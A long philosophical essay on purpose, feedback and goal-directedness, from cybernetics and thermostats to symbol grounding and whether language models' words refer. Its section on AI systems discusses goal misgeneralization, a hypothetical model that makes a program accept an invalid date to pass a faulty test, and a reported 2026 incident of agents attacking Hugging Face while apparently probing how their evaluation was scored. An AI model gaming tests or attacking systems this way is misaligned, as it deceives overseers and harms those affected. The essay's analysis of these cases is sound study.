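The definition was meant to separate the idea of purpose from final causes. A final cause, as scientists understood it, would be a later event that brings about an earlier one, such as a turtle's laying of eggs causing it to come ashore. Scientists rejected this, and many became wary of purposes too. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) quotes the biologist Colin Pittendrigh, who recalled that for a while his colleagues would say only that a turtle "came ashore and laid its eggs", not that it came ashore to lay them. In a torpedo's feedback loop, each cause comes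 before its effect. A signal arrives from the ship, the error in the heading moves the rudder, and the torpedo turns. Rosenblueth and colleagues could therefore call the torpedo purposeful and still regard it as fully deterministic.

They also used the idea to explain a medical condition. When a patient with a damaged cerebellum tries to lift a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects behaves the same way, so they suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. But this case is also a problem for their definition, because the patient is plainly trying to drink yet never reaches the final condition.

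A smaller difficulty is that Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet their scheme has a class of purposeful behaviour without it, which includes a frog's strike at a fly. They probably meant that a signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some point, even if it only sets off the strike.

### Taylor's criticism and the reply

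Seven years later, the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950). He pointed out that, by the original paper's definition, a motionless object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. His more serious objection was about how we identify a machine's goal. A torpedo's run ends at a ship, but it also ends in an explosion and then in scrap metal on the seabed. We call the ship the goal because we know what torpedoes are for. Taylor thought people tacitly bring in human purposes in this way whenever they name the goal of an inanimate process. He also used the example of a compass needle, which swings back to north whenever someone pushes it aside. He thought purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, though the agent need not be conscious of either.

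Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that Taylor "emphatically object[ed]" to almost everything in their paper, but they kept their position. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a person or mechanical controls are driving. They also denied that a designer's intentions settle what a machine's goal is, since a weapon could pursue people its designer never meant to kill.

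The weapon is a good answer to Taylor. Anyone standing near it needs to know what it steers towards, and knowing what its designer wanted would give them the wrong answer. But Rosenblueth and Wiener also unnecessarily conceded that the compass needle behaves purposefully, with its resting position as the goal. As von Glasersfeld points out, the magnetic field alone determines where the needle comes to rest, just as the wind determines the direction of a weather vane. A thermostat, by contrast, compares the sensed temperature with a reference value inside it. At 20 °C it turns the heater on if the dial is at 22 and off if the dial is at 18. Rosenblueth and Wiener could have used this difference to exclude the compass, but only by looking inside the machine, which their method ruled out.

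### The cat at the mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two problems that are harder to answer. Matthew Tugby discusses both in his short book *Teleology* (2024) and in an article from the same year.

One problem for feedback accounts of goals is the missing goal-object. A dog trapped in a cave paws at a door that never opens, so its behaviour never leads to the outcome that is supposed to be its goal. The problem is worse when scientists search for an element that doesn't exist, because no signal from the element can correct their search.

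The other is the problem of multiple goals. A cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse comes out. Its crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also the goal of catching a bird. Behaviour alone doesn't make either one the real goal.

One repair is to define the cat's goal by what it would do, so that its goal might be to catch a mouse if it would chase and catch one that appeared. Scheffler replied that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it is not crouching there for cream. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, adds a case in which the cat has the goal but fails the test. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but it would ignore one that came out because its owner would offer it salmon just as the mouse appeared.

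One could add "provided the cat's goal stays the same", but that makes the definition circular, since it was supposed to explain what a goal is. Requiring only that the cat's relevant internal properties stay the same avoids the circularity and handles the salmon case. It doesn't help with a bird of prey that means to kill but regularly only wounds, because what the bird would do suggests that wounding is its goal. One could also add "provided nothing interferes", but that requires defining interference without mentioning the goal. Tugby thinks these failures are a reason to take seriously the view that being directed at a goal is a real property of some systems, which explains how they would behave and can't be reduced to that behaviour.

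Frederick Adams and others proposed instead that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. In a thermostat, the position of the dial would be that representation. Critics find it absurd to say that a thermostat represents anything to itself.

We can account for the missing goal without deciding whether the dial represents anything. If the heater breaks while the dial is at 20 °C and the room cools to 12 °C, the thermostat keeps its switch closed, but it would open the switch if sunshine warmed the room to 20 °C. The setting and the wiring together determine how the switch would respond, and the setting exists now even if the room never reaches 20 °C.

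A cat has no dial to read, so it is harder to tell which of several possible goals it has. Powers complained that qualitative arguments had never settled the issue of inner purposes, and his test for the controlled variable uses interference instead. Someone could block the mousehole and open another one along the wall. If the cat moves to the new hole, it is not just resting in a favourite spot, and if it stays there when a bird lands outside the window, it is probably not waiting for just any prey. Such tests rule out possible goals one at a time. They might never distinguish "catch a mouse" from "catch a small furry thing that runs", but the cat may not distinguish these either, in which case there is no further fact about its goal to find.

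### If feedback is enough, thermostats have goals

If negative feedback is enough for having a goal, a thermostat set to 20 °C has the goal of keeping the room at that temperature. The device may be little more than a metal strip that bends as it warms and a switch that the strip opens, so many people find it absurd to say it has a goal and conclude that feedback is not enough.

John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence partly to keep it apart from cybernetics, was willing to attribute beliefs and goals to a thermostat, which others found absurd. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he gave it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He agreed that nobody needs these attributions to understand a thermostat, but he used the example because such a simple device makes it easy to see what attributing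 a belief or a goal involves.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a test for when such attributions are worth making. In *True Believers* (1981), he described the intentional stance, in which one predicts what a system will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and will act sensibly given them. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already expect. The assumption is far more useful for a chess program. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from the state of its circuits, but a moderate player can predict that it won't give away its queen. A thermostat is much closer to the lectern, because anyone who knows about the metal strip can predict its behavior without mentioning goals. Dennett thought there was no sharp boundary between the thermostat and a person, only a long series of systems for which the stance is more and more useful.

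This seems to make a system's goals depend on how clever the observer is. Someone who could calculate every current in the chess program's circuits wouldn't need to mention its goals. Dennett answered that this person would still miss something real. Programs running on quite different circuits all protect their queens, and a list of currents doesn't show what these programs have in common.

The pattern Dennett had in mind is different from human interest in the outcome. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau rejects the idea that a system has a goal only if somebody cares about the state it maintains. There may be forms of life that nobody will ever discover, and they would still have goals. And caring a great deal about whether a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal.

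### Marbles, pendulums and kidneys

Some theorists thought that having a goal is a matter of degree. The philosopher Ernest Nagel called behaviour plastic if it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if the system adjusts when something threatens to prevent the outcome. Both come in degrees, because one system can cope with a wider range of changes than another. A marble in a bowl troubled these theorists because it seems to meet both criteria, since it returns to the bottom from any side and after any push that doesn't knock it out.

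*Teleology* considers simply accepting this, so that a marble would be goal-directed to a very low degree and a homing missile to a much higher one. Nagel himself refused, because then "well nigh all processes" would have goals and the term would no longer distinguish anything. He required in addition that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. Bedau went through the possible readings of this condition and found a counterexample to each:

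| Added condition | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, since gravity and the local temperature, which changes the band's length, both affect it |
| At least two independent forces restore the state | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles that regulate water in a mammal's blood fail, since each responds only to the blood |
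| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent | Most systems with real goals fail, since a working regulator matches its correction to the disturbance |

Nagel's last version allowed the system itself to bring about the match between disturbance and correction, as long as the laws of nature alone did not. For example, when a Watt governor is unhitched from its engine, its arms can be in any position at any engine speed. Bedau replied that a marble in a bowl meets the same condition, because it stops returning to the bottom if someone shatters the bowl. He concluded that the approach fails because it tries to define goals without mentioning values.

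That conclusion may be too quick, because shattering a bowl is not much like unhitching a governor. Take a marble in a bowl of thick syrup and a room with a heater whose output is proportional to the error. Both can obey the same equation,

d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*

where *x* is the distance from the bottom of the bowl in one case and from the set temperature in the other, and *k* is how quickly the system returns. An observer who saw only the values of *x* could not tell them apart. But if someone cuts the wire from the temperature sensor, the heater can still produce as much heat as before and merely no longer produces it at the right times. Shattering the bowl removes the force itself. The marble has no part that carries information about its position separately from what pushes it back, so there is no wire to cut. The requirement of negative feedback therefore excludes marbles and pendulums,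 including the one with the magnet, without appealing to values. It still lets in thermostats.

### More loops, more ways, or a reference value of one's own

Suppose that the thermostat is at the bottom of a scale. We then need to know what moves a system up it.

Having more feedback loops does not seem to be enough to give a system goals. An office block with 500 thermostats does not have more of a goal than a cottage with one. How the loops are connected matters more. If a window is open, a thermostat can only keep the heater on. A person can close the window, put on a jumper or ring the landlord, and will usually try one of these when another has failed. This is Nagel's plasticity, and it requires something that detects when one method has failed and switches to another.

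Some writers think that whether a feedback system has goals depends on who sets its reference value, which in a thermostat is the user. Von Glasersfeld quotes Gertrudis van de Vijver's view that a genuinely purposive system must also construct the representation of its purpose itself. The cybernetician Gordon Pask had made a related distinction between a purpose *for* a system and a purpose *in* it. If someone designs a cigarette lighter because they are tired of buying matches, the purpose for the lighter exists before the lighter does.

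But the source of a goal can't by itself determine whether a system has that goal. A cook who makes an omelette because a customer ordered one still has the goal of making it, and keeps trying if the first one sticks to the pan. A thermostat wouldn't become more purposeful if a random number generator set its dial. Unlike the thermostat, the cook has other goals that can change this one. The cook will abandon the omelette if the kitchen catches fire, whereas a thermostat will keep regulating the temperature of an empty house until someone turns it off. In Powers's hierarchy, a higher loop does a simple version of this when it adjusts the reference value of a lower one.

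Other philosophers think no amount of control is enough to give a system goals. Taylor required belief and desire, and Bedau thinks an account of goals has to mention what is good. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground the norms of behaviour in how a system maintains itself, which would exclude a thermostat because its survival doesn't depend on the temperature of the room. Okasha, in *Goal attributions in biology*, asks whether statements that attribute goals are literally true and, if not, whether they reflect a human bias or a useful way of thinking.

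Part of this disagreement is about the word "goal". If having a goal means steering towards something and being able to fail to get there, then a feedback loop with a reference value has one. It seems pointless to deny that a thermostat has a goal in this sense when we would readily say that a guided missile does. If having a goal means that the outcome matters to the system, feedback does not provide that, and it is not obvious that more loops or more flexibility would. Taylor's requirement also helps little with an unfamiliar machine, because people are usually trying to find out whether the machine has desires in the first place.

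### What an AI system is trained for, told to do and steers towards

Even the weaker meaning raises a practical question about AI systems. Suppose a company trains a language model by rewarding it when its programs pass their tests, and a user then asks it to fix the errors in a program that handles dates. The objective in the training, the objective in the prompt, and whatever the running system steers towards when something gets in its way may differ.

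The training objective is part of the system's history. Biologists often use history to explain what a heart is for, citing what hearts did that led natural selection to preserve them. On the feedback account, however, a system's goal depends on how it is organised now. A model with fixed weights no longer receives the loss or reward that shaped it, so "its goal is to predict the next token" describes its training and may be false of the running system.

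In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided the obstacles on the way, so it was competently pursuing something other than what its training had rewarded.

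A goal stated in a prompt is a little like the setting on a thermostat's dial, because a user can change it without rebuilding the system. But the dial is wired to the switch, whereas a sentence in the prompt affects the outcome only if the model's processing makes later actions depend on it. One can test for this dependence by changing the sentence and checking whether the behaviour changes to match, even when there are obstacles.

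A faulty test would be a good obstacle for the program that handles dates. As long as all the tests are right, correcting the program and passing the tests require the same work. Suppose somebody adds a test that expects 30 February to be a valid date. A system that steers towards a correct program should leave the date invalid and report the test, while one that steers towards passing tests will make the program accept the date. We can't tell from the prompt or the reward which of these the system will do.

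The same kind of doubt applies to a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how their evaluation was scored, not by stealing the answers. The agents' persistence showed that they were pursuing something, but persistence alone did not show which of the two it was.

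### Putting a number on goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned an idea close to Dennett's into a formula. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

The goal takes the form of a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number. For a single choice, the assumption that the system pursues *U* leads to the prediction that it will choose action *a* with a probability *p*(*a*) proportional to

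exp(*β* × expected *U* of *a*)

If *β* is 0, all actions are equally likely, and the larger *β* is, the more the prediction favours the best action. The researcher uses whichever *β* predicts the system's behaviour best. With *n* actions available, the score is the average of

log₂ *p*(*a*) − log₂(1/*n*)

over the choices that the system makes. For a series of choices, the scores add up.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. If it finds the cheese nine times out of ten, it scores 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. Any system also scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect, because assuming that it pursues that outcome doesn't favour any action over another.

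MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on agents in a small grid world with a cliff to avoid. The score fell as they made the agents act at random more often. It also fell when they made the goal easier to satisfy, because more actions then served it equally well and knowing the goal was less help in predicting the agent's choice.

A thermostat does very well by this measure. If it turns the heater on whenever the room is too cold and off whenever it is too warm, it gets the full 1 bit for each decision. A system that always chooses correctly among eight actions gets 3 bits, so more versatile systems do score higher. But MEG compares the goal only with random guessing, not with a simple mechanical description. Dennett placed the thermostat near the lectern because such a description predicts its behavior as well as the goal does.

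Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked a different question: how far does a model use the abilities it has to achieve a goal it has been given? A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. To separate these, they first tested each model on the parts of a task and worked out how well a system with those abilities could do on the whole. The measure is then

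(actual result − random result)/(attainable result − random result)

The tasks included building towers from blocks whose heights the model could measure only imprecisely, so a careful builder would measure more than once. Suppose random choices give a tower of 20 cm, and a model capable of building one of 30 cm builds one of 26 cm. It scores 0.6, because it gained 6 of the 10 cm it could have added to the random result. A less able model that could reach only 24 cm, and did, would score 1, although its tower is lower.

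Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. A model's score for how fully it used them was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its plain performance, which suggests that the measure captures something other than skill. Motivational prompts made only a moderate difference. The models date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the method can be applied to newer ones.

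A low score may mean that the model stopped trying too soon, or that it was steering towards something else, such as a short answer. It may also mean that the model can't combine abilities that it showed separately, which would be a lack of skill after all. The measure doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it assesses performance only against the goal that the researchers set.

Researchers can use MEG to search for goals that nobody set, by trying many utility functions and keeping the one that predicts best. Scheffler's problem then returns. If the cheese always smells and nothing else does, the mouse scores exactly the same for seeking cheese as for seeking the smell. To distinguish the two goals, researchers have to put the smell on one side and the cheese on the other. And if any utility function is allowed, a clockwork toy that always turns left gets the highest possible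 score for the goal of turning left. Researchers have to exclude such goals by deciding in advance which outcomes a system could sensibly be said to pursue. Taylor would have recognised that human purposes enter here, but they affect only the list of candidate goals. Whether the mouse follows the smell or the cheese when the two are separated does not depend on what anyone wanted it to do.

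## Could feedback make a system's internal states mean something?

A mouse that follows a smell to some cheese is steering towards something, but this doesn't show that anything in its head is about cheese. Steering only requires a signal that changes as the mouse gets closer, and such a signal need not be true or false. If a state inside the mouse does have semantic content, that content has to come from something other than an experimenter's interpretation.

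### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

For symbols in a computer, this is called the symbol grounding problem. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, illustrated it with a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up one unknown string of characters leads only to more unknown strings, so the learner never reaches anything outside the dictionary. A person who already speaks another language might manage it, as cryptologists do with ancient languages, because they know a good deal about the world and about what people write. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a program that only manipulates symbols faces the same task.

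Such a program sorts and combines symbols by their shapes. People can read the results as statements about horses, just as they can with the marks in a book. Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, explains that for the philosopher John Searle, written marks have derived intentionality, meaning they are about something only because people use or interpret them that way. A thought has intrinsic intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

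One standard reply is that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad objected that finding the right way is almost the whole problem of explaining cognition. He proposed two kinds of sensory representation beneath the symbols. Iconic representations are analog copies of the sensory patterns that things produce, and comparing them lets a system tell one horse from another. Categorical representations keep only the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and anything else the system might confuse with them. A neural network could learn to detect these features, and the word "horse" would name what the network picks out. New words could then be defined using grounded ones, so someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" could learn "zebra" from a description.

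Correlation alone can't explain how the detector could make a mistake. If it also responds to cows on dark nights, we want to say that it has mistaken a cow for a horse, but its responses fit equally well with its being an accurate detector of horses-or-cows-in-the-dark. Correlation is also too common to be enough for representation. In an email that a correspondent posted as *Affordance Competition Hypothesis*, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek points out that if correlation were enough, a person's heartbeat would represent their running speed.

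*Kick-starting concept formation with intrinsically motivated learning* (Mannella and Tummolini, 2023) adds that only someone who can see both sides of a correlation can use it to decode a state. A scientist can watch the horse and the detector together, but the system that contains the detector has only the detector's output.

### Starting from the loop

Cisek (1999), in *Beyond the computer metaphor*, argued that the grounding problem is an artificial mystery. It arises because theorists describe behaviour as computing a response to a stimulus, which covers only the steps from receiving information to starting an action. Because they leave out the rest of the feedback loop, the symbols they find between those two points seem unconnected to anything.

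Zlatev's *A hierarchy of meaning systems based on value* quotes a passage in which Cisek starts from an animal's bodily needs, which make some inputs desirable and others undesirable before the animal has any symbols. The animal acts to get more of the desirable inputs and less of the undesirable ones, and its perceptions have meaning as cues to favourable situations or warnings of bad ones. On this view, a mouse has an internal state that tracks the smell of cheese because that state helps it keep itself fed. This role makes the state a sign of food, without anyone having to attach that meaning to it.

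This reverses the usual order of explanation, which is its main attraction. It explains why a smell should mean anything to a mouse, which a theory of detectors doesn't address. But it doesn't yet explain how the state could be wrong, because an error in control is different from a mistake about the world. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C and correctly senses that the room is at 18 °C, it has a control error of two degrees but has made no mistake. If someone then puts a lamp under the sensor, the sensor may read 20 while the rest of the room cools to 14. The control error is now zero, yet if the thermostat represents the temperature of the room at all, it is wrong by six degrees.

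Zlatev raises a different worry, that social meanings interact with the meanings that come from bodily needs but aren't determined by them. Sunlight matters to a plant because the plant needs it to live, but people had to learn the convention that makes a handshake matter to them. Religious values can even lead people to act against their own survival. If Zlatev is right, Cisek's account can be correct about mice and still leave out most of what people talk about.

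### A hand that closes on nothing

The psychologist Mark Bickhard developed interactivism, a theory that tries to explain how a system can be mistaken. On this theory, a state represents by indicating what would happen if the system acted in a certain way. The indication can be false, and the system can find this out by acting. Bickhard rejected the idea that a state represents whatever normally causes it.

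Suppose a robot is looking for mugs to pick up. When its camera receives certain patterns, the robot goes into a state that an engineer might label "graspable". The robot doesn't use that label. The state matters because it lets the robot predict that if its hand moves to a certain place and closes, the fingertips will press against something while they are still about 8 cm apart. When the robot closes its hand, the fingertip sensors stay at zero and the fingers meet, because the mug was a reflection in a glass door. The robot compares this result with the prediction, cancels the state, and looks again from another angle.

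The robot can discover its mistake without an onlooker to see that there is no mug, because it receives evidence against its own prediction and changes what it does next. In this sense, the state is a mistake from the robot's own point of view. The state would have been mistaken even if the robot had gone elsewhere and never tested it, because closing its hand where it expected the mug still wouldn't have met resistance. A simple thermostat can't discover its mistake in this way. It has no prediction about how quickly the room should warm up, so nothing it receives could alert it to the lamp.

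A related philosophical theory is success semantics, on which a belief's content is whatever has to be true for the actions it guides to succeed. Mannella and Tummolini object that such theories assume too much. An action, unlike a mere movement, aims at an outcome, and it succeeds by reaching that outcome. The content of the "graspable" state therefore depends on the content of a goal, which also has to be explained.

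Mannella and Tummolini's solution is a learning process that doesn't need goals with content at the start. They imagine a four-month-old who shakes a rattle by accident. In their model, sensory patterns and motor programmes both map to points in a single internal space. At first the points are meaningless. Each time the system moves, it adjusts both mappings to reduce the distance between the movement's point and the point for the resulting sensations. As it learns, a single point comes to stand for both a pattern of sensation and the movement that would produce it, so the system can use the point as a goal. When they tested this in a simulated object-manipulation task, the system learned categories that spanned several senses and used them to choose actions.

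The simulation shows how a system could acquire goals by experiencing the effects of its own movements. It doesn't show whether a learned point represents the rattle or only the noise and feel that follow a shake.

Bickhard's theory has the same difficulty. Suppose a fault makes the robot's fingertip sensors report pressure at the predicted moment, and the hand closes on nothing again. If the "graspable" state means only that closing the hand will produce a pressure signal, it is now true, although we would like to call it false because there is no mug. Bickhard held that a system represents an object through a large network of connected predictions, which helps somewhat. After a real grasp, the robot should be able to lift its hand and see the mug rise, then tip the mug and hear water fall. With a jammed sensor and no mug, these predictions would soon fail. But every prediction in the network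 still concerns what the robot would sense, so adding more makes the robot harder to fool without extending the content beyond the robot's own signals.

### What a state was selected to do

Teleosemantics connects the state to the mug through the state's history. Its best-known versions, by the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, use the same historical explanation that biologists give of what a heart is for. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. Likewise, a state can have the function of tracking something even when it fails to track it, so the theory allows a state to be mistaken.

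For Dretske, a state comes to represent a condition when learning or evolution gives it control of a movement because the state indicated that condition. Millikan bases content on how part of the system uses the state. The content is whatever normally had to be true for that use to succeed in the way that led selection to preserve it. The robot's training kept the connection between the "graspable" state and closing the hand because there was usually something to hold. The state is therefore false when the hand closes on nothing, whether or not a sensor is jammed.

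Interactivism needs a loop that can run now, while teleosemantics needs a history of feedback, and a system can have either without the other. Suppose someone cuts the wires from the robot's fingertips. It can no longer discover a failed grasp by touch, so the state loses that part of its content according to Bickhard's theory. According to teleosemantics, the content stays the same because the history hasn't changed. Now suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and happens to assemble an exact copy of the original robot with its wires intact. The copy's hand works and it can find its own mistakes, but according to teleosemantics none of its states has any content yet, because nothing selected them for anything. Donald Davidson made the human version of this story famous as "Swampman".

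Many people find this verdict on the duplicate hard to accept, since the duplicate would pick up mugs exactly as well as the original. Defenders reply that a heart formed by lightning wouldn't be *for* pumping either. The reply is consistent, but it shows that teleosemantics explains where a state's standard comes from. How much a system can do when it falls short of that standard depends on the feedback loops it has at the time.

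### Searle's answer to the robot

Searle would accept neither theory. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he matches shapes according to the rules and passes back answers that a native speaker could have written. He understands no Chinese, so he concluded that running a program doesn't make a computer understand Chinese either.

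One reply Searle discussed was to put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. He answered that he could do the robot's work from the same room. Some of the characters he received would now come from the camera, and some of those he passed out would drive the motors, but he wouldn't know this. The sensors and motors would give him more symbols to process but no understanding of them. He also remarked that anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim he was attacking, because they accept that understanding takes more than symbol manipulation.

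Feedback theorists can agree with this last point, and also that connecting a camera isn't enough. The robot in Searle's story would need to predict the results of its movements and correct itself when the predictions fail. Searle could follow rules for that too without knowing what any of it was about.

But Searle's ignorance shows less than he thought. In the story he does the work of one component, and nobody supposes that a single component has to understand what the whole system understands. If a tiny clerk in someone's head passed on nerve signals by hand, the person would still know that she was reaching for a mug, even though the clerk would not. Searle replied to an earlier version of this objection that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, leaving no larger system. That is harder to say about the robot, because its loop runs through its arms and the table,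 which would remain outside his head even if he memorised the rules.

The disagreement may be about consciousness. According to Thompson, Searle thinks that a state can have intrinsic intentionality only if it is at least potentially accessible to consciousness. If so, no arrangement of feedback loops could convince him that the robot's states have intrinsic intentionality unless it also made the robot conscious. Someone who thinks that a state can have content without being accessible to consciousness has no reason to accept that requirement, and the Chinese room does not provide one.

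### Flies, food or small dark things

In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, including McCulloch and Pitts, reported that some fibres in a frog's optic nerve respond strongly to small dark objects moving across its view. In a pond, such objects are mostly flies, and the frog snaps at them. It will also snap at a small pellet that someone moves past it.

The frog's state could be about flies, food, or small dark moving things. All three readings fit the frog's successful control of its food supply, because the three usually occur together in the pond. Millikan's theory supports the food reading, since snapping helped frogs survive only when they swallowed something nutritious. Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, favoured the small dark moving thing because that is what the frog's visual system can pick out. Jerry Fodor used cases like this one to argue that natural selection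 can't settle which reading is right, because wherever all the small dark things are flies, selecting frogs that snap at flies also selects frogs that snap at small dark things.

An experimenter could find out which goal an animal has by separating the candidates and seeing which one the animal followed. The same kind of experiment is less helpful for finding out what an internal state is about. The frog snaps at the pellet, so its state responds to small dark things. But if the state is about food, a frog that mistook the pellet for food would also snap at it. The experiment shows what triggers the state, but not whether the frog has made a mistake.

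We learn more from what the animal does after the mistake. Toads stung by a bee learn to leave bees alone. Such a toad no longer treats every small dark thing alike, so "small dark thing" becomes a worse description of what it is looking for. If it also came to ignore pellets after swallowing a few, that would support "food" as the description. Feedback can therefore rule out some readings, and more of them in an animal that can learn from more kinds of failure. It probably never leaves only one reading, since no toad is likely to do anything that distinguishes "food" from "food that isn't a bee".

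### Control without any content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, the best-known radical enactivists, think it is a mistake to look for content in the frog. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argue that a tree's rings vary with its age without representing it, and that adding natural selection to such a correlation doesn't turn it into a representation. They accept that evolution has shaped frogs to respond to flies, and that the frog's behaviour is therefore directed at flies, but they deny that anything in the frog represents a fly correctly or incorrectly. On their view, content begins with people who share a language and hold one another to standards of truth.

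*The illusion of internal models in biological movement* makes a similar criticism of the neuroscience of movement. It objects that researchers often take a burst of activity in the motor cortex to mean "elbow angle" without explaining where that meaning comes from. Keijzer (2002), in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, takes a milder position. He accepts that embodied control involves internal states, but thinks they differ so much from traditional representations that they need another name.

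Hutto and Myin's description leaves out little in the frog's case, where one state triggers one movement. The robot's case is different if many of its actions depend on whether it takes a mug to be there. After the failed grasp, it doesn't try to lift or tip anything, and it may plan a route through the space where the mug seemed to be. Saying that the robot had taken a mug to be there and no longer does is much shorter than describing each change separately, and it also lets us predict changes in actions nobody has yet observed. That seems a good reason to call the state a representation, although some enactivists would say that this is only a convenient way for observers to describe the robot.

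Hutto and Myin's own account also has a gap. If the first people to share a language had no states with content, their practices had to produce content from interactions that had none. Hutto and Myin think social conventions can explain this, but critics ask how creatures could agree on a convention or notice a breach of it without already representing something.

### Plato and prime numbers

A person can believe that Plato taught Aristotle, that 17 is prime and that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. No feedback loop connects the believer to any of these subjects, because Plato is dead, the number 17 has no location and Holmes never existed.

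Pezzulo, in *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation*, proposes that the earliest mental content came from mechanisms that predicted the results of movements, and that evolution later used these mechanisms for thinking. An animal that can predict what will happen when it reaches can also run the prediction without reaching. This plausibly explains how someone thinks about a coffee table in another room. Thoughts about Plato are harder to explain this way, because no movement one could simulate would lead to him.

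To explain how the mind represents abstract things, Bickhard proposed that a second process in the mind can interact with the first, much as the first interacts with the world. If the first process involves trying a door three times before giving up, the second could pick out the "three times" and apply it to knocks or steps. This may work for small numbers, but the belief that there are infinitely many primes is about more numbers than anyone could count, and people seem to reach it by reasoning.

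The usual explanation of how names refer is social. Saul Kripke argued that a speaker can refer to someone by picking up the name from other speakers, who picked it up from others, in a chain that leads back to people who knew the person. The speaker may be wrong about nearly everything else about that person. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) repeat Kripke's point that someone with quite mistaken beliefs about who the logician Kurt Gödel was can still use "Gödel" to refer to him.

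Control theorists can accept all this by saying that feedback gives content to some states, and that language and reasoning extend that content to the rest. Harnad's theory already had this form. Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues (2016) later calculated that about 1% of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the others. If definitions can carry meaning, a person needs relatively few words with a direct connection to the world. But once control theorists accept that people can refer to Plato through other people's words, they need a further argument to show that a language model can't.

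### Can a model's words refer?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière asked Harnad's question about language models, which turn words into vectors, or lists of numbers. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025), Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish sensorimotor, communicative, epistemic, relational and referential grounding. Referential grounding is the kind that matters here, because it connects a representation to the thing it is about. The other kinds could be present without it. A thesaurus, for instance, records relations between words without connecting any of them to things.

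Mollo and Millière use a version of teleosemantics. A model's internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and past selection gave it the function of carrying that information. Neither condition requires a body or a camera. A model can meet the first through text, because what people write about Paris depends on Paris. The second is harder to meet in pretraining, which rewards a state for predicting the next word whether or not the text is true. Mollo and Millière think pretraining may still be enough in limited domains, where researchers have found internal states that track features of the world. Training on human preferences makes their case stronger. If raters mark down an answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, training favours states that keep track of where the tower is.

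Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, read the paper as saying that current models overcome every kind of grounding problem once we take such training into account. Floridi and colleagues attribute a weaker claim to it, that models might achieve referential grounding by these routes.

This argument faces the same problem as the frog case. Raters reward answers they believe, so training on their preferences selects both for true answers and for answers raters accept, which are usually the same. When raters share a misconception, the training will reward it. The model's answer is then a success if the state's function is to track what raters accept, but a mistake if its function is to track the truth. The training history doesn't obviously favour either reading, although a history that included checks against measurements would favour the truth-tracking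 one.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reach a similar conclusion without relying on the model's internal functions. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) starts from Kripke's tradition, on which a word's reference depends on its history in a community. People produced the strings in a model's training data while talking about things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough to connect the model's words to the world. The argument is modest and leaves open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers. A speaker who picks up "Plato" from a teacher intends to use it as the teacher did, whereas an ant that happens to trace the letters in sand has no such intention, and its marks don't refer to anyone. Unlike the ant, a model produces the word because of how people have used it, but it is disputed whether that can take the place of the speaker's intention.

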